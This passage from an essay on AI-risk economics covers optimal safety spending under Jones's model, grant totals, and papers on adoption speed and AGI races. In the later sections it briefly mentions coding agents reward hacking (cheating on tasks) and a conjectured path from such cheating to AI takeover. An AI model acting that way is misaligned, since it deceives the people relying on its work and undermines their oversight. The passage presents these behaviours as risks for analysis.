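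Dividing the right-hand side by ten corrects this. In the main example, the first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so purely selfish people should spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The optimal amount is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. If people also value one future generation, even a 1% risk justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP.

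Jones's case for heavy spending therefore needs either a risk above the 1% in the main example or some concern for people not yet born. Both are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

### What is actually spent

Nobody seems to have published a total for current spending on AI safety. The best available figures cover only grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, lists 11 grant-makers whose AI safety grants total about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Some of the figures are guesses, and a few grants may be counted twice. Even so, spending has grown fast. An estimate quoted in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put all AI safety spending in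 2017 at about $9 million.

American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of it. For the total to reach 1% of GDP, companies and governments would have to be spending about 165 times as much as the grant-makers. AI companies spend a good deal on safety, including OpenAI's extra computing for monitoring and the staff Anthropic reassigned, but they have disclosed nothing to suggest that they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

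Despite the gap, there may not be enough researchers or good projects for society to usefully spend $300 billion on safety research next year. Slowing AI down may be the only way to spend on that scale quickly. The lost output would count as spending, just as most of the "spending" in the pandemic was activity that people gave up. If AI would add one percentage point a year to growth, delaying it by a year would leave GDP about 1% lower in each later year than without the delay.

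### Waiting for the danger to show itself

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. The disaster they model is milder than Jones's because the economy survives it, but some of the damage is permanent. For example, schools that come to depend on language models may be unable to stop using them even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

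In the economists' numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster begins after 20 years on average and causes yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back to the old one. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

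The next table follows from their equations. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, but it improves faster.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have switched, if the technology improves 0.6 points a year faster | The same, if it improves 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
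| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it could do in a sector exceeds what it produces there. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a short delay matters less. For smaller harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

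In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them, much as Pinter's firms buy too much AI. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both mistakes, but a regulator would need to know the likely damage in each. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough years had passed without a disaster.

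Years without a disaster are weaker evidence about AI risk than the economic model assumes, because the technology keeps changing. Ten such years with weak AI systems would be little evidence about the risk from a much stronger one. METR, for example, judged Anthropic's risk to be low mainly because its AI models were limited.

### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), where he assumes that people discover harms by using AI, so they discover them sooner when more people adopt it.

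This example uses a two-period model, as Gans does, with invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the expected net benefit is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 in each period, so nobody should adopt AI.

If full adoption reveals whether AI is harmless and people can then stop, they still expect to lose 0.05 in the first period. But the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, because they continue only if AI has proved harmless. The total is 0.535, so they should adopt AI everywhere at once, despite the expected loss in the first period.

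If they can't stop using AI, full adoption yields −0.095, because harmful AI would keep doing damage in the second period. The best choice is then to adopt AI in about 46% of the economy, which has an expected value of about 0.09. That is enough use to give a fair chance of discovering the harm, and it limits how much of the economy is stuck with AI if it is harmful.

The two sides therefore disagree much more about how people discover harm than about caution. Gans also finds that waiting makes sense when adoption is irreversible and laboratory tests can reveal the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that possibility for later work.

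Both are right about some kinds of reward hacking. A firm that tries a coding agent on a project with good backups can reverse the decision in an afternoon, and it will discover kinds of cheating that no benchmark contains. An agent with control of live payments could do irreversible damage, so a firm has good reason to test it elsewhere first. Testing can also do harm, as Hugging Face found out. Neither learning from use nor learning from tests helps with a danger that may first appear as a catastrophe, unless smaller incidents give warning and people act on them.

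### Speed when nobody chooses it

In all these papers, the ideal pace is the one a single decision-maker would choose for everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks at companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

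When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though they expect it to leave them worse off. As an invented example, suppose the winner's prize is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs every company 5, whoever causes it. With three companies in the race, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A fourth would raise it to 32% and have a one-in-four chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. The fourth company expects to lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 if it stays out and 0.32 × 5 − 0.25 × 0.68 = 1.43 if it joins, so it does better by joining. A company could therefore sincerely warn about AI and build it anyway "[b]ecause other firms are racing," as Dziuda put it in UChicago Harris's (2026) report on the paper.

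This matters for Jones's recommendation because giving companies more money doesn't always make them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always speed up AGI, but raise or lower the risk depending on whether the number of companies is above or below that threshold. When there are few companies, they may spend the money on safety as well as speed. A public project that put safety first could also help. So could a company's binding promise to slow down, because its rivals would then slow down too.

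*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares extra safety work with a slower pace. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A common rule that slowed all three, so that the same progress took 69 months, would reduce it to 4.1%. One company slowing down alone would achieve only part of this reduction. The difference between the two approaches depends heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up with time even when companies devote little computing power to it.

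Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can slow companies down as well as speed them up, because a company may hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. If Gans is right that harms come to light through use, such waiting can be a loss, because every company would like another to go first.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

The main objection to all this work is that the probabilities are guesses. Jones calls the yearly risks in the first paper "completely made up", and the difference between 1% and 2% determines whether society runs the AI for decades or never starts it. The survey of AI researchers collects opinions about an event that has never happened. Running ten million simulations doesn't help much, because they rely on the assumption that every risk between zero and 2% is equally likely.

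But anyone who wants to spend almost nothing is also guessing that the risk is tiny, that money can't reduce it, or that lives are worth far less than governments assume. The calculations show how much a person should want to spend, given their beliefs. With Jones's other assumptions and the corrected costs, anyone who puts the risk at 5% should want to spend trillions of dollars a year.

There is even less evidence about how much the spending would reduce the risk. No one knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, nearly all of it or almost none. How the benefit changes as spending rises is also a guess. Jones assumes that the first dollar reduces risk the most, which may not be true of research into a general way to prevent reward hacking.

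Valuing extinction at $10 million per person is also questionable. As Jones acknowledges, the method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because humanity could not recover from it. If they are right, the recommended spending is too low.

Jones's figures cover every kind of AI catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, rather than reward hacking alone. Greenblatt's path from cheating to a takeover has several conjectural steps, and nobody knows what share of the total risk it represents. If reward hacking accounted for a tenth of a 10% risk, it would pose a 1% risk. Under the corrected version of Jones's main example, selfish people should spend nothing to reduce a risk that small.

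That result reflects the assumed curve more than what the first few billion dollars would achieve. At $10 million for each of about 340 million Americans, a $1 billion programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by one in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, the programme would have to eliminate only one part in 17,000 of the removable half. Jones's curve implies that $1 billion would achieve less than this, which seems too pessimistic for the best projects available today. It is therefore much easier to justify spending several times as much as the grant-makers now do than to justify spending a tenth of GDP.
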